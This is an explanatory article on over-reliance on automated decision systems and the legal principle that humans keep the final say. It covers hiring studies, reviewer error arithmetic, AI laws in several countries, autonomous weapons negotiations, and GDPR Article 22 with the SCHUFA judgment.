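# Over-reliance on AI and the principle that humans have the final say over machine decisions

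## How people and machines share a decision

Over-reliance on AI means following a machine's output when that output is wrong. It is a legal problem as well as a psychological one, because many laws and professional codes let officials, doctors and employers use software for important decisions on condition that a person makes the final decision. This condition is the human dominance principle, which holds that humans keep final authority over, and responsibility for, decisions that involve machines. Legislators seldom use the phrase and usually write of human "control", "oversight" or "primacy". The principle protects people from a machine's mistakes only if the person making the final decision notices them, and researchers have found for decades that people often do not.

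Suppose a hiring manager has one post to fill and 200 applications. A software tool scores each CV against the job description and lists the applicants from best match to worst. The tool is an automated decision system, a term for any software whose score, ranking, recommendation or action makes or guides a decision. The manager has time to read perhaps 30 applications properly. The decision is hers whether she works down the list from the top, ignores the ranking, or uses it to check a choice she has already made.

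*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, each search has opened with a list of 100 candidates recommended by an algorithm, which the recruiter may use or skip. Recruiters skipped the list and searched by hand for 21,695 of the 58,765 vacancies in the study, or about 37%.

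### Four ways to divide the work

The manager's tool could do more than rank. A person and a machine can divide a decision in four broad ways. Asking what happens if the person does nothing is a quick way to tell these arrangements apart.

In its most limited role, the machine only advises. A hiring manager, for example, receives a score or ranking of applicants, weighs it against whatever else she knows, and decides whom to interview. No applicant gets an interview unless she makes that decision.

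The machine can also propose a decision for a person to approve. The tool picks five people to invite, drafts the invitations and waits for the manager to approve them. Nothing is sent without her approval, but she is still only checking the tool's choices rather than making her own.

The machine can also act under the supervision of a person who can stop it. The tool sends invitations and rejections at six o'clock unless the manager intervenes, so the letters go out even if she has gone home early.

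The machine can also act alone, sending each letter as soon as it has scored the application, with nobody able to stop it.

Engineers and lawyers usually describe these arrangements in terms of a loop. A person who uses the tool's ranking to decide, or who must approve its proposal, is "in the loop". A person who watches and can stop the machine is "on the loop". When the machine acts alone, the human is "out of the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test for the first two. A human is in the loop if the process can't produce an output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can redirect or halt it.

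The difference between a gate and a switch is easy to miss. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a widely used scale of automation levels in 2000. At level 5, a gate, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, a switch, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Level 6 is only one step further towards automation on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role has changed in kind. The hiring case supports their argument, because an overworked manager who has to approve decisions causes a backlog, while one who only has a veto lets through rejections that no human has read.

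"Watching" can also mean different things. Baum and Laux distinguish a supervisor who can intervene before an output takes effect from one who reads the logs every week. The weekly reader can change the tool's settings for the future, but applicants the tool has already rejected will have received their letters. One person may also hold several roles at once. In their example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change (a gate), can overrule the choice of route (a switch), and is too slow to intervene in emergency braking.

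Some researchers would drop the metaphor of a "human in the loop" altogether. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace it to the remote control of machines, where signals travel from a sensor to a controller and instructions travel back. A decision about a job applicant has no such return path. Their main objection is that the phrase reassures readers without telling them what the person sees, when that person can step in or whether stepping in has any effect. That seems right about the phrase as companies use it. The objection applies less to the gate and the switch, although they specify only what happens by default. Baum and Laux similarly point out that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging it is in the loop but oversees nothing. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as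 at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene.

### Following, rejecting and missing

Whenever a person has a say in the decision, they can err by following the machine when it is wrong (over-reliance) or by rejecting its output when it is right (under-reliance). Parasuraman and Riley introduced the older terms for these errors, misuse and disuse, in 1997.

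Both terms describe behaviour rather than feelings. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress the difference between reliance and trust, because people can have one without the other. A manager who thinks little of the ranking may follow it anyway when a deadline is an hour away, while another who admires the tool may still read every CV. Many studies have asked people how much they trust a tool, but their answers would not reveal whether they follow its mistakes. Over-reliance also has more than one cause. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available information, but people may also go along with a machine to save time.

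Appropriate reliance is harder to define than over-reliance or under-reliance. The simple definition is following the machine when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, also reports a stricter definition, under which the person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A manager who accepts everything the tool says on a day when it happens to be right every time meets the simple definition but not the stricter one, because she would have followed bad advice just as readily.

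Errors also differ in how the machine contributes to them. An error of commission is acting on bad advice. For example, the tool ranks a weak applicant first because his CV repeats the wording of the advertisement, and the manager invites him to an interview. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the tool warns of gaps and inconsistencies in employment histories but overlooks a false date. The manager would have spotted the date if she had read the CV unaided, but she misses it because she has stopped looking for such problems herself.

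Omissions are the harder errors to see because there is no output to question. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a proposal for evaluating clinical software, describes how doctors treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. The more a doctor trusts the system to catch problems, the stronger that evidence seems. An earlier experiment, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compared people doing the same tasks on the same events with and without an automated aid, and traced omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to general complacency. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail.

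With a ranked list, there is no sharp line between errors of commission and errors of omission. Ranking an applicant 140th is a sort of advice, and a manager who reads his file and agrees that he is weak may be committing an error of commission. If she never scrolls that far, the effect is the same as if the system had not mentioned him, and any error is one of omission. At Jobindex the recommended list stops at 100, so a recruiter who relied on it alone would never see the rest of the database.

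### A hundred yes/no decisions

A ranking is hard to mark right or wrong, so suppose instead that a tool judges whether each of 100 applicants is qualified for interview, and that someone can later establish the correct answers. The tool gets 10 wrong. A reviewer sees each output and either follows or overrides it. An override is any human act that rejects, changes, reverses or stops what the machine has produced. The reviewer follows 7 of the 10 wrong outputs and overrides 9 of the 90 right ones.

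| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong | 7 (error) | 3 (correct) | 10 |
| Machine right | 81 (correct) | 9 (error) | 90 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

She accepts 7 of the machine's 10 wrong decisions, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and overrides 9 of its 90 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. Because she corrects three errors but adds nine, she and the machine together make 16 errors, compared with 10 for the machine alone.

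The percentages mislead at first sight. Over-reliance of 70% looks like the scandal and under-reliance of 10% like a detail, yet the detail produces more of the errors, because the machine is right nine times as often as it is wrong and so gives her many more chances to spoil a good answer. In general, if the machine's error rate is *e*, the reviewer's over-reliance *o* and her under-reliance *u*, the pair's error rate is

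*e* × *o* + (1 − *e*) × *u*

and review reduces errors only when (1 − *e*) × *u* is smaller than *e* × (1 − *o*), that is, when she spoils fewer decisions than she repairs. With this machine and 70% over-reliance, she could afford to reject two of the 90 right outputs and still come out ahead. Three would be break-even.

The result also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If the same reviewer, with the same two rates, uses a tool that errs in 40 cases out of 100, she follows 28 wrong outputs and rejects 6 right ones. That makes 34 errors, compared with 40 for the tool alone, so her review helps. If the tool errs in only 2 cases, the expected total with her review is about 11, compared with 2 for the tool alone. A reviewer who reduces errors when the tool is poor can therefore add them when it is good, although in practice her rates would probably shift as she learned how good the tool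 was.

A reviewer who followed all 100 outputs without reading them would have 100% over-reliance and would make 10 errors, six fewer than the reviewer who checked them. Nobody would call that appropriate reliance, and it would leave the 10 applicants the machine misjudged with no protection. The count also treats every error as equally bad, although turning away a qualified applicant, who may lose a job as a result, is worse than wasting an hour interviewing an unqualified one. If the three decisions she corrected mattered on average more than three times as much as the nine she made wrong, her review was worth having.

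An inspector also could not judge her by how often she overrode the machine. She did so in 12 of 100 cases, which looks like independent judgment, but the machine was right in nine of those 12.

The table does not show what she would have decided alone. In perhaps four of the seven cases where she followed a wrong output, she would have reached the right answer unaided. In the other three she might have made the same mistake anyway. Raees and Papangelis point out that the usual measures do not separate these cases. To tell them apart, experimenters ask for the person's own answer, show the machine's, and then ask for a final decision. This lets experimenters count how often people abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and how often seeing the machine's answer leads them to correct a mistake. Of the 22 studies in the pair's review, 20 used this method. It is seldom possible in an office,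 because the manager sees the tool's ranking before she has formed her own judgement.

### The final say and the judgement behind it

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States about their control over hiring decisions when they use AI. Nearly all felt that they alone were in control. One director said his organisation used no AI for "real decisions" in hiring, but described using it to draft the interview themes, questions and scoring rubrics. Another recruiter said she could "almost blindly" forward the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved, and felt in control because she was still responsible. The sample is small and the accounts are the recruiters' own, so the interviews cannot establish how many hiring decisions would have been different without AI. They do show how someone can have full formal authority over a decision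 but become involved only after software has determined what counts as a good answer.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people each had four minutes to pick three of five applicants for a job. Four of the five were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. Participants chose both groups at similar rates when they had no AI advice or even-handed advice. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions. The participants were online volunteers with little time, and few were experienced recruiters. Still, the experiment reveals a bias that counting errors would miss, because the applicants were so evenly matched that almost any single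 choice was defensible, and the bias appears only across many choices.

Machine recommendations do not always make human decisions worse. At Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers compared a woman's chance of selection with a man's, where 1.0 means parity. The ratio was 0.70 for the machine's top picks, 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the machine's list, and 0.85 for recruiters who looked at it and then searched further. Unlike the participants in the experiment, these recruiters could look beyond the list, and the most balanced selections came from the searches they made after consulting it. However, the recruiters chose when to consult the list, so the vacancies may have differed, and gender balance is only one measure of a good shortlist.

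In both studies, people chose differently once they had seen a machine's suggestions. Tony Bader, a technology executive, writes in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a final signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. The EDPS goes further and recommends that organisations treat a system as though it were deciding on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The law gives the hiring manager the final say on the assumption that she will judge the list independently, but using the list changes how she judges.

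## What the human dominance principle claims and which laws state it

The legal meaning of the hiring manager's final say depends on where she works. None of the five texts below contains the words "human dominance". Together they state four separate claims, often as if they were a single claim, but a law can state one without the others.

### Four claims under one name

Most people take the human dominance principle to mean that humans have the final say when they disagree with a machine about a case. For example, a hiring manager may interview an applicant even if an AI tool ranked that applicant 140th.

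Another claim is that responsibility stays with humans. Some person or organisation must answer for the outcome, by explaining it, paying for it or accepting punishment, and "the computer did it" is no defence. This can hold even when the decision is fully automated. An employer whose tool rejects applicants overnight, with nobody able to stop it, can still owe them compensation. A person can also have the final say and bear little responsibility. In many countries, for example, the losing party in a case cannot sue the judge for deciding wrongly.

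A weaker requirement is that humans must be able to correct, stop or reverse what a machine does. A person can have this power for years and never use it. The manager who went home early had it, because she could have stopped the six o'clock letters, and her view would have prevailed if she had formed one.

The most demanding claim is that only humans may make certain decisions, even if a machine would decide better and everyone affected would accept the result. A human veto over the machine's decision does not satisfy this claim, because a person must make the decision rather than let the machine's stand.

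All four can apply to single decisions or to a whole system. If a city council votes to let software issue parking permits and can vote to end the arrangement, it has the final say over the system, even if no human has the final say over any particular permit. When people disagree about whether a law "keeps humans in control", some may mean control over single decisions and others control over the whole system.

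### Five texts and their legal force

Vietnam has the broadest statute of the five. In Article 4 of *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 March 2026, the National Assembly made it a principle that AI "shall not replace human authority and responsibility". The article also requires human oversight and the capacity for human intervention over "all decisions and actions" of AI systems. Taken literally, this covers every message that a spam filter sorts, which is more than people could review individually.

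Another English translation of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), printed in the newspaper Viet Nam News, has "human control and intervention". This wording is stronger, because control is a heavier duty than oversight, and intervening is more than being able to intervene. The government offers its own translation "for reference only", so the Vietnamese text is authoritative. Later articles support the weaker reading, in which people must oversee systems and be able to intervene. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can do both, and requires deployers to keep intervention possible during use.

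Article 27 is stricter about public authorities. AI may not replace the authority and decision-making responsibility that the law gives to an official, and the official is responsible for reviewing the machine's results. This combines a final say with human responsibility and comes close to reserving official decisions for humans, though it is unclear how close. For example, a provincial office might let software renew licences whenever the form is complete. If Article 27 protects only the official's legal power to decide, the office may do this as long as the official can refuse a renewal. But if "reviewing" means looking at each result, the software may only prepare renewals for the official to approve.

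These duties are legally binding, and violators of the law face administrative penalties or prosecution. The National Assembly also prohibited anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying the mechanisms for human oversight. The law exempts AI that serves only defence, security or cryptography. It also gives systems already running before March 2026 another 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. So in late 2026, much of the AI that Vietnamese officials and doctors have used longest is not yet fully subject to the law.

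Kazakhstan's statute *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is also binding, but its principle is vaguer. Article 9 requires the preservation of "human autonomy and free will in decision-making" without identifying whose. For example, a recruiter given a ranked list of applicants can still decide freely, but the applicant ranked last has no say in the decision. Article 8 is clearer. It requires owners and users to keep continuous control of a system, to the extent that their role allows, and makes everyone involved in creating and operating it legally responsible according to their role.

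Article 17 then sorts AI systems by how independently they decide. A low-autonomy system produces recommendations, forecasts or options, and a person always makes the final choice. A medium-autonomy system makes decisions, but a person can correct or cancel them. In a high-autonomy system, human correction is "completely excluded or technically impossible". Kazakhstan's law does not ban high-autonomy systems. It leaves the details to other laws, and its list of prohibited AI, which includes systems for manipulating people and for social scoring, does not mention irreversible machine decisions. It is hard to see how an owner can keep "continuous control" over a system whose decisions nobody can cancel, unless control means only the ability to set the system's limits and switch it off. If it does, the law requires people to control AI systems but not the decisions those systems make.

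China's highest court took the opposite approach for judges. Its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bar AI from deciding any case in place of a judge, however far technology advances. Judges may treat AI output only as a reference, the person who decides bears final responsibility, and users may stop using an AI tool at any time. This is the clearest reserved decision of the five because a lawyer could not get round it even by proving that a new model reaches better verdicts.

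The document is judicial policy that applies in courts nationwide, not legislation. Most of it promotes AI, with targets for 2025 and 2030 and a long list of uses, including software that warns when a judgment deviates from the usual standards. The Supreme People's Court treats these warnings as references too. But a judge who expects the software to flag an unusual sentence, perhaps to her superiors, still has a reason to choose the usual one.

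Colombia's Constitutional Court set out a similar rule when it reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena upheld an autistic child's claim against a health insurer over the cost of his therapy. The judge had asked ChatGPT questions about the case and copied the answers into the ruling. In judgment T-323 of 2024 the Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had already reached and justified his decision before he used the chatbot. The court held that AI can support judges but cannot replace them in weighing evidence, reasoning or deciding. It also ordered the council that administers the courts to issue guidelines. The order binds the council, and the court's reasoning is precedent for other judges.

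It is hard to tell from a written ruling whether a judge consulted the machine before or after making up his mind, since he can write his reasons in any order. If he consulted it first, the recruitment experiment in the previous section suggests that the machine's answer may have influenced him, even if he could later give sound reasons of his own.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021, has the widest reach but is not binding. It states without exception that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability. It is more flexible about the final say, allowing humans to cede control "in limited contexts" as long as the choice is theirs, which gives them a final say over systems. But it says a human should make the final determination in decisions about life and death, and where effects are irreversible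 or hard to reverse.

| Text | Final say | Human responsibility | Power to intervene | Reserved decisions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's law | For public officials | Yes | Yes | Arguably, decisions that the law gives to officials | Binding statute |
| Kazakhstan's law | Only over low-autonomy systems | Yes | Not over the decisions of high-autonomy systems | None | Binding statute |
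| Supreme People's Court | For judges | Yes | Users may stop using the tool | All judicial decisions | Judicial policy |
| Colombia, T-323 | For judges | Yes | Not at issue | Judicial reasoning and decisions | Binding order and precedent |
| UNESCO | For grave or irreversible decisions | Yes | Through human oversight | Life and death, "as a rule" | Voluntary |

Human responsibility is the only claim that all five make in full. It is also the easiest for a government to adopt, because it requires no change in how anyone uses the machine. The EU AI Act, which has its own section below, focuses on making oversight and intervention possible.

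### The decision to kill

The case for reserving a decision for humans is strongest where a machine would otherwise choose whom to kill. The target has no hearing beforehand, and nobody can reverse a death the way an employer can reopen a rejected application or a court can free a prisoner. The laws of war also require judgements about particular people in the moment, such as whether a man holding a rifle is trying to surrender. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls leaving such decisions to an algorithm "a moral red line" and says better technology would not remove the problem.

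Reserving all "life and death" decisions for humans would nevertheless be too broad. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, without asking a doctor. Requiring a human to approve each shock would kill patients. The patient has also agreed to the device in advance, and it acts for his benefit. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles also raises few objections, as long as it hits only missiles. The strongest case is for reserving decisions to use force against people who have not consented to it. General AI laws tend to leave these decisions out. Vietnam's statute covers "all decisions and actions" but exempts defence.

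Diplomats and campaigners who want to reserve this decision for humans usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control that is only nominal. For example, an operator who has ten seconds to approve each target and sees only a coloured box labelled "hostile" is in the loop but cannot tell whether the label is right. A naval commander, by contrast, might launch a missile that will seek out enemy radar for 20 minutes in an area of sea that she knows contains no civilian ships. Nobody approves the final target, but she arguably has more control over who dies than the operator does.

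In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer two conditions that explain the difference. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. The commander can meet both conditions if she knows the missile and the area well. Tracking fails if a hospital ship might sail into range and the missile could not tell its radar from a warship's. The operator fails the tracing condition every time he approves a label he cannot assess.

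Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It recommends that states restrict the targets, duration, area and scale of use for all other autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase leaves open whether a human must judge each attack or only the decision to deploy the weapon.

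Governments have debated such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". By September 2026 more than 70 states supported the group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the experts' final report did not fully reflect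 their progress, but considered it a good enough basis for negotiations.

The parties met in Geneva in November and did not open those negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives an openly critical account of how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Around two o'clock on the final night, the draft on screen was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

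The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States had asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that either support negotiating a binding instrument or are only open to it.

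Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted it. Three days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

The existing laws of war apply to every weapon, so NPR goes too far when it concludes that weapons able to make life-and-death decisions will remain "unregulated" for at least two years. Russia cites these laws as a reason why no new rules are needed. International law already contains the claim about responsibility because, as Hinds points out, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon remains responsible for the lawfulness of the attack. States disagree over whether the law also requires a human to make the decision to kill, and whether it should.

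### Dignity and accountability

Arguments from dignity hold that anyone who seriously harms another person owes it to them to understand what the harm means, for example that it ends a life or takes away a family's home. On this view, a machine sorts people by measured features and understands nothing, so its decision to inflict serious harm wrongs the victim even if a conscientious human would have made the same choice. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013. The argument supports reserving grave decisions for humans but gives little reason to reserve minor ones, such as issuing parking permits.

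Its assumptions about people are easier to attack than its assumptions about machines, which some philosophers would also dispute. An artillery crew fires at a map reference without seeing who is there, and a benefits officer with 60 files to clear before lunch may understand very little about any of the claimants. If everyone were entitled to be understood before suffering harm, much of modern warfare and administration would violate that entitlement even without AI. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the related point that officials also decide by general categories, so a preference for individual treatment does not automatically favour them. A statistical tool may take account of more facts about a person than a hurried official does.

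In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a reply that does not depend on the official's attention. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be people who could themselves face judgment. A juror knows he may one day be a defendant, which a machine will never be. This is a good account of why juries matter, and it holds even if some jurors are inattentive. It helps less with weapons. A drone pilot on another continent faces hardly more danger from the people below than the software does, so if the pilot's exposure is what matters, remote warfare is already hard to justify with a human pilot.

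The argument from accountability is easier to set out in steps. Robert Sparrow gave a well-known version in *Killer Robots* (2007), which runs roughly as follows:

1. When a machine wrongfully kills someone, it must be possible to hold somebody responsible.
2. People are responsible only for what they could control or foresee.
3. Nobody can control or foresee what a sufficiently autonomous machine will do in a particular case.
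4. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.
5. So it is wrong to let such a machine decide whom to kill.

The weak point is the inference that nobody is responsible for an act that nobody could foresee. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground cannot foresee which child it will bite, but she is to blame for letting it loose. A commander who releases a weapon she knows is unpredictable is also to blame. The law does not even need blame to require compensation. Article 29 of Vietnam's law normally requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate the victim, even if the deployer followed every rule. The deployer may then ask the provider or developer for reimbursement. Humans remain responsible under that rule even though nobody had the final say in the case.

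Defenders of the argument reply that paying compensation does not establish criminal guilt. Most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a commander who tested a weapon carefully may have had none of these when it killed a family. The same is true when a conventional missile has a faulty fuse, yet few people conclude that a human must steer every missile. The argument is a good reason to ban weapons that their users cannot predict, as the ICRC proposes. It is a weaker reason to require a person to approve each attack, particularly since an operator who could not realistically have prevented a death may take the blame for it.

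### Error correction and democratic legitimacy

The most practical argument is that machines make mistakes and people can catch them. Those two facts are not enough, because a reviewer can also add more errors than she corrects, as in the earlier example of 100 applicants. Huq objects that once a machine is more accurate than the people it assists, a right to a human decision can make outcomes worse across the population. The section on whether human review improves decisions examines how often that happens.

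One argument for giving humans the final say does not depend on their being more accurate than machines. Suppose ten employers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their managers err independently, a qualified person who applies to all ten can expect one wrongful rejection on average, and the chance of being rejected by all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten employers instead use the same tool, with the same 10% error rate and no human check, the average number of wrongful rejections is unchanged, but one qualified applicant in ten is rejected by every employer and has nowhere left to apply. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to this kind of systematic exclusion in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022).

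Real managers share prejudices, so their errors are never fully independent, and if all ten follow the tool, they reproduce its errors. Employers could also limit repeated errors by using different tools or letting rejected applicants appeal to a person. The argument therefore supports some human check, but not necessarily a human final say over every application. It also weakens as machines improve, so the Chinese ban on replacing judges, which applies however good the technology becomes, needs a different justification.

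Democratic legitimacy could justify the principle. The argument is that public power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can ultimately control it. Parliaments maintain that control by giving powers to officials whom ministers can question and dismiss, and whose decisions courts can review. An automated system contains choices that no official has made, such as how many honest claimants it may wrongly refuse for each fraud it prevents. If an engineer at a supplier sets that threshold, someone voters cannot control is exercising public power, so on this view officials must make the decision themselves.

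A sceptic can accept everything except the last step, because parliament may authorise the machine, set the threshold by statute and publish it. That would arguably be more democratic than leaving the trade-off to caseworkers' unwritten habits. Similarly, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act already permits a fully automated administrative decision if a legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion.

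Germany's condition about discretion also suggests the reply. Legislators give officials discretion because they cannot foresee every case, and so cannot write a rule in advance that covers them all. A model that learns a rule from past cases may not solve this problem either, if nobody can explain the rule well enough for citizens to contest it. John Danaher raised this concern in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). The case for a human decision is much stronger where the law deliberately leaves room for judgement. A final say over the system is enough for democratic control when the law leaves nothing to judge, as with a licence that everyone who completes the form must receive.

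### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand for reasoned and individual treatment, and harmful effects on others. He finds that none justifies such a right and instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

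In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs. Of 1,000 benefit claims that a tool scores at a 20% risk of fraud, about 200 should be fraudulent. Huq's right is broader. It includes existing standards of due process, privacy and equality, and would let a claimant challenge the tool's design and performance. A right to a human decision gives the claimant only a person who may be less accurate than the tool and whose reasoning nobody can test on 1,000 cases.

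The broader standards are essential because calibration alone guarantees very little. Suppose 10% of claims from one district are fraudulent and 20% from another. A tool that scored every claim at its district's average rate would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not distinguish between claims within a district. It would also score an honest claimant in the second district as twice the risk of an honest claimant in the first. A better tool could narrow that gap. But Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that, when two groups have different rates and prediction is imperfect, no score can be calibrated for both groups and also give equal average scores to their honest members and equal average scores to their dishonest ones. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up, and engineers cannot settle that choice by improving the tool. Huq could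 reply that legislators or courts should make the choice once, for the whole system, and the argument from democratic legitimacy would support him.

His proposal also needs a fact to calibrate against. For most claims, investigators can eventually establish whether there was fraud, and a bank learns whether a borrower repaid. No later event reveals whether ten years was a just sentence, or whether destroying an ammunition store was worth the expected deaths of four civilians next door. A developer can train a machine to predict what judges or commanders would say, but its score would measure agreement with them, not whether they were right. Huq himself judges the limits of machine decisions by what predictive tools can technically do, and by that test sentencing and the use of force are among the hardest decisions to hand over.

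## When human involvement is real enough to count in law

Before anyone can use a right like the one Huq proposes, a court has to establish that a machine made the decision. The same problem arises under many existing laws, which protect people only from decisions that software makes alone. Employers can easily avoid these laws. If a tool rejects 170 of 200 applicants, a manager can click "confirm" beneath the list, and officially a human has rejected them. The applicants gain nothing from this, but they may lose the right to learn about the tool, contest its result or have a person look at their applications.

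New York City's law on hiring software suggests how much can depend on the way human involvement is defined. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to publish bias audits of hiring software, but only if the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human conclusions. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer judges for itself whether its software meets the definition and can publish nothing if it decides the software does not.

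Legislators and judges have tried to close this gap by asking whether the human involvement was meaningful. Involvement is meaningful if the person has the authority, information, time and competence to change the result. Laws differ on who has to prove this and what happens when nobody can.

### The word "solely" in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the law even if the person affected never objects.

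There are three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A decision falls outside Article 22 if a human takes a real part in making it. Human review afterwards, at the request of the person affected, is a safeguard for decisions that fall under the article. A company that hires a competent reviewer to handle complaints has provided this safeguard, but its original decisions are still solely automated and still need one of the three exceptions.

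Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. In one example from the guidelines, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post may be able to show that automatic sifting is necessary, because nobody could read them all. That would be much harder to argue for 200 applications, which a manager could read in a few days.

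The guidelines are influential but do not bind courts. They also leave open whether a decision rests "solely" on software when an experienced person with full authority follows its score nearly every time because the score is the most informative thing in the file. This difficult question reached the Court of Justice in a case about credit.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in outline, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

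In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that argument in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court reached this result in three steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning and can include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human involvement.
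3. The score significantly affected the woman, because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain a score whose workings it did not know, while SCHUFA, which did know them, would not have to explain anything. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA.

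After this judgment, a bank clerk's signature is no longer enough to show that a human made the decision. But the test makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how lenders use its scores. The same score counts as a decision if the lender almost always follows it, but only as information if the lender weighs it against payslips and savings. SCHUFA may not know how a particular lender uses the score.

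The court also gave no figure for "strongly", and a rate of agreement could not provide one. Suppose a lender's decisions match the score in 95% of cases. Its staff might be copying the score, or studying each file and reaching the same answer because the score is accurate. To find out, a court would need to know what the staff would have decided without the score, which is as hard to establish for the lender as for the hiring manager.

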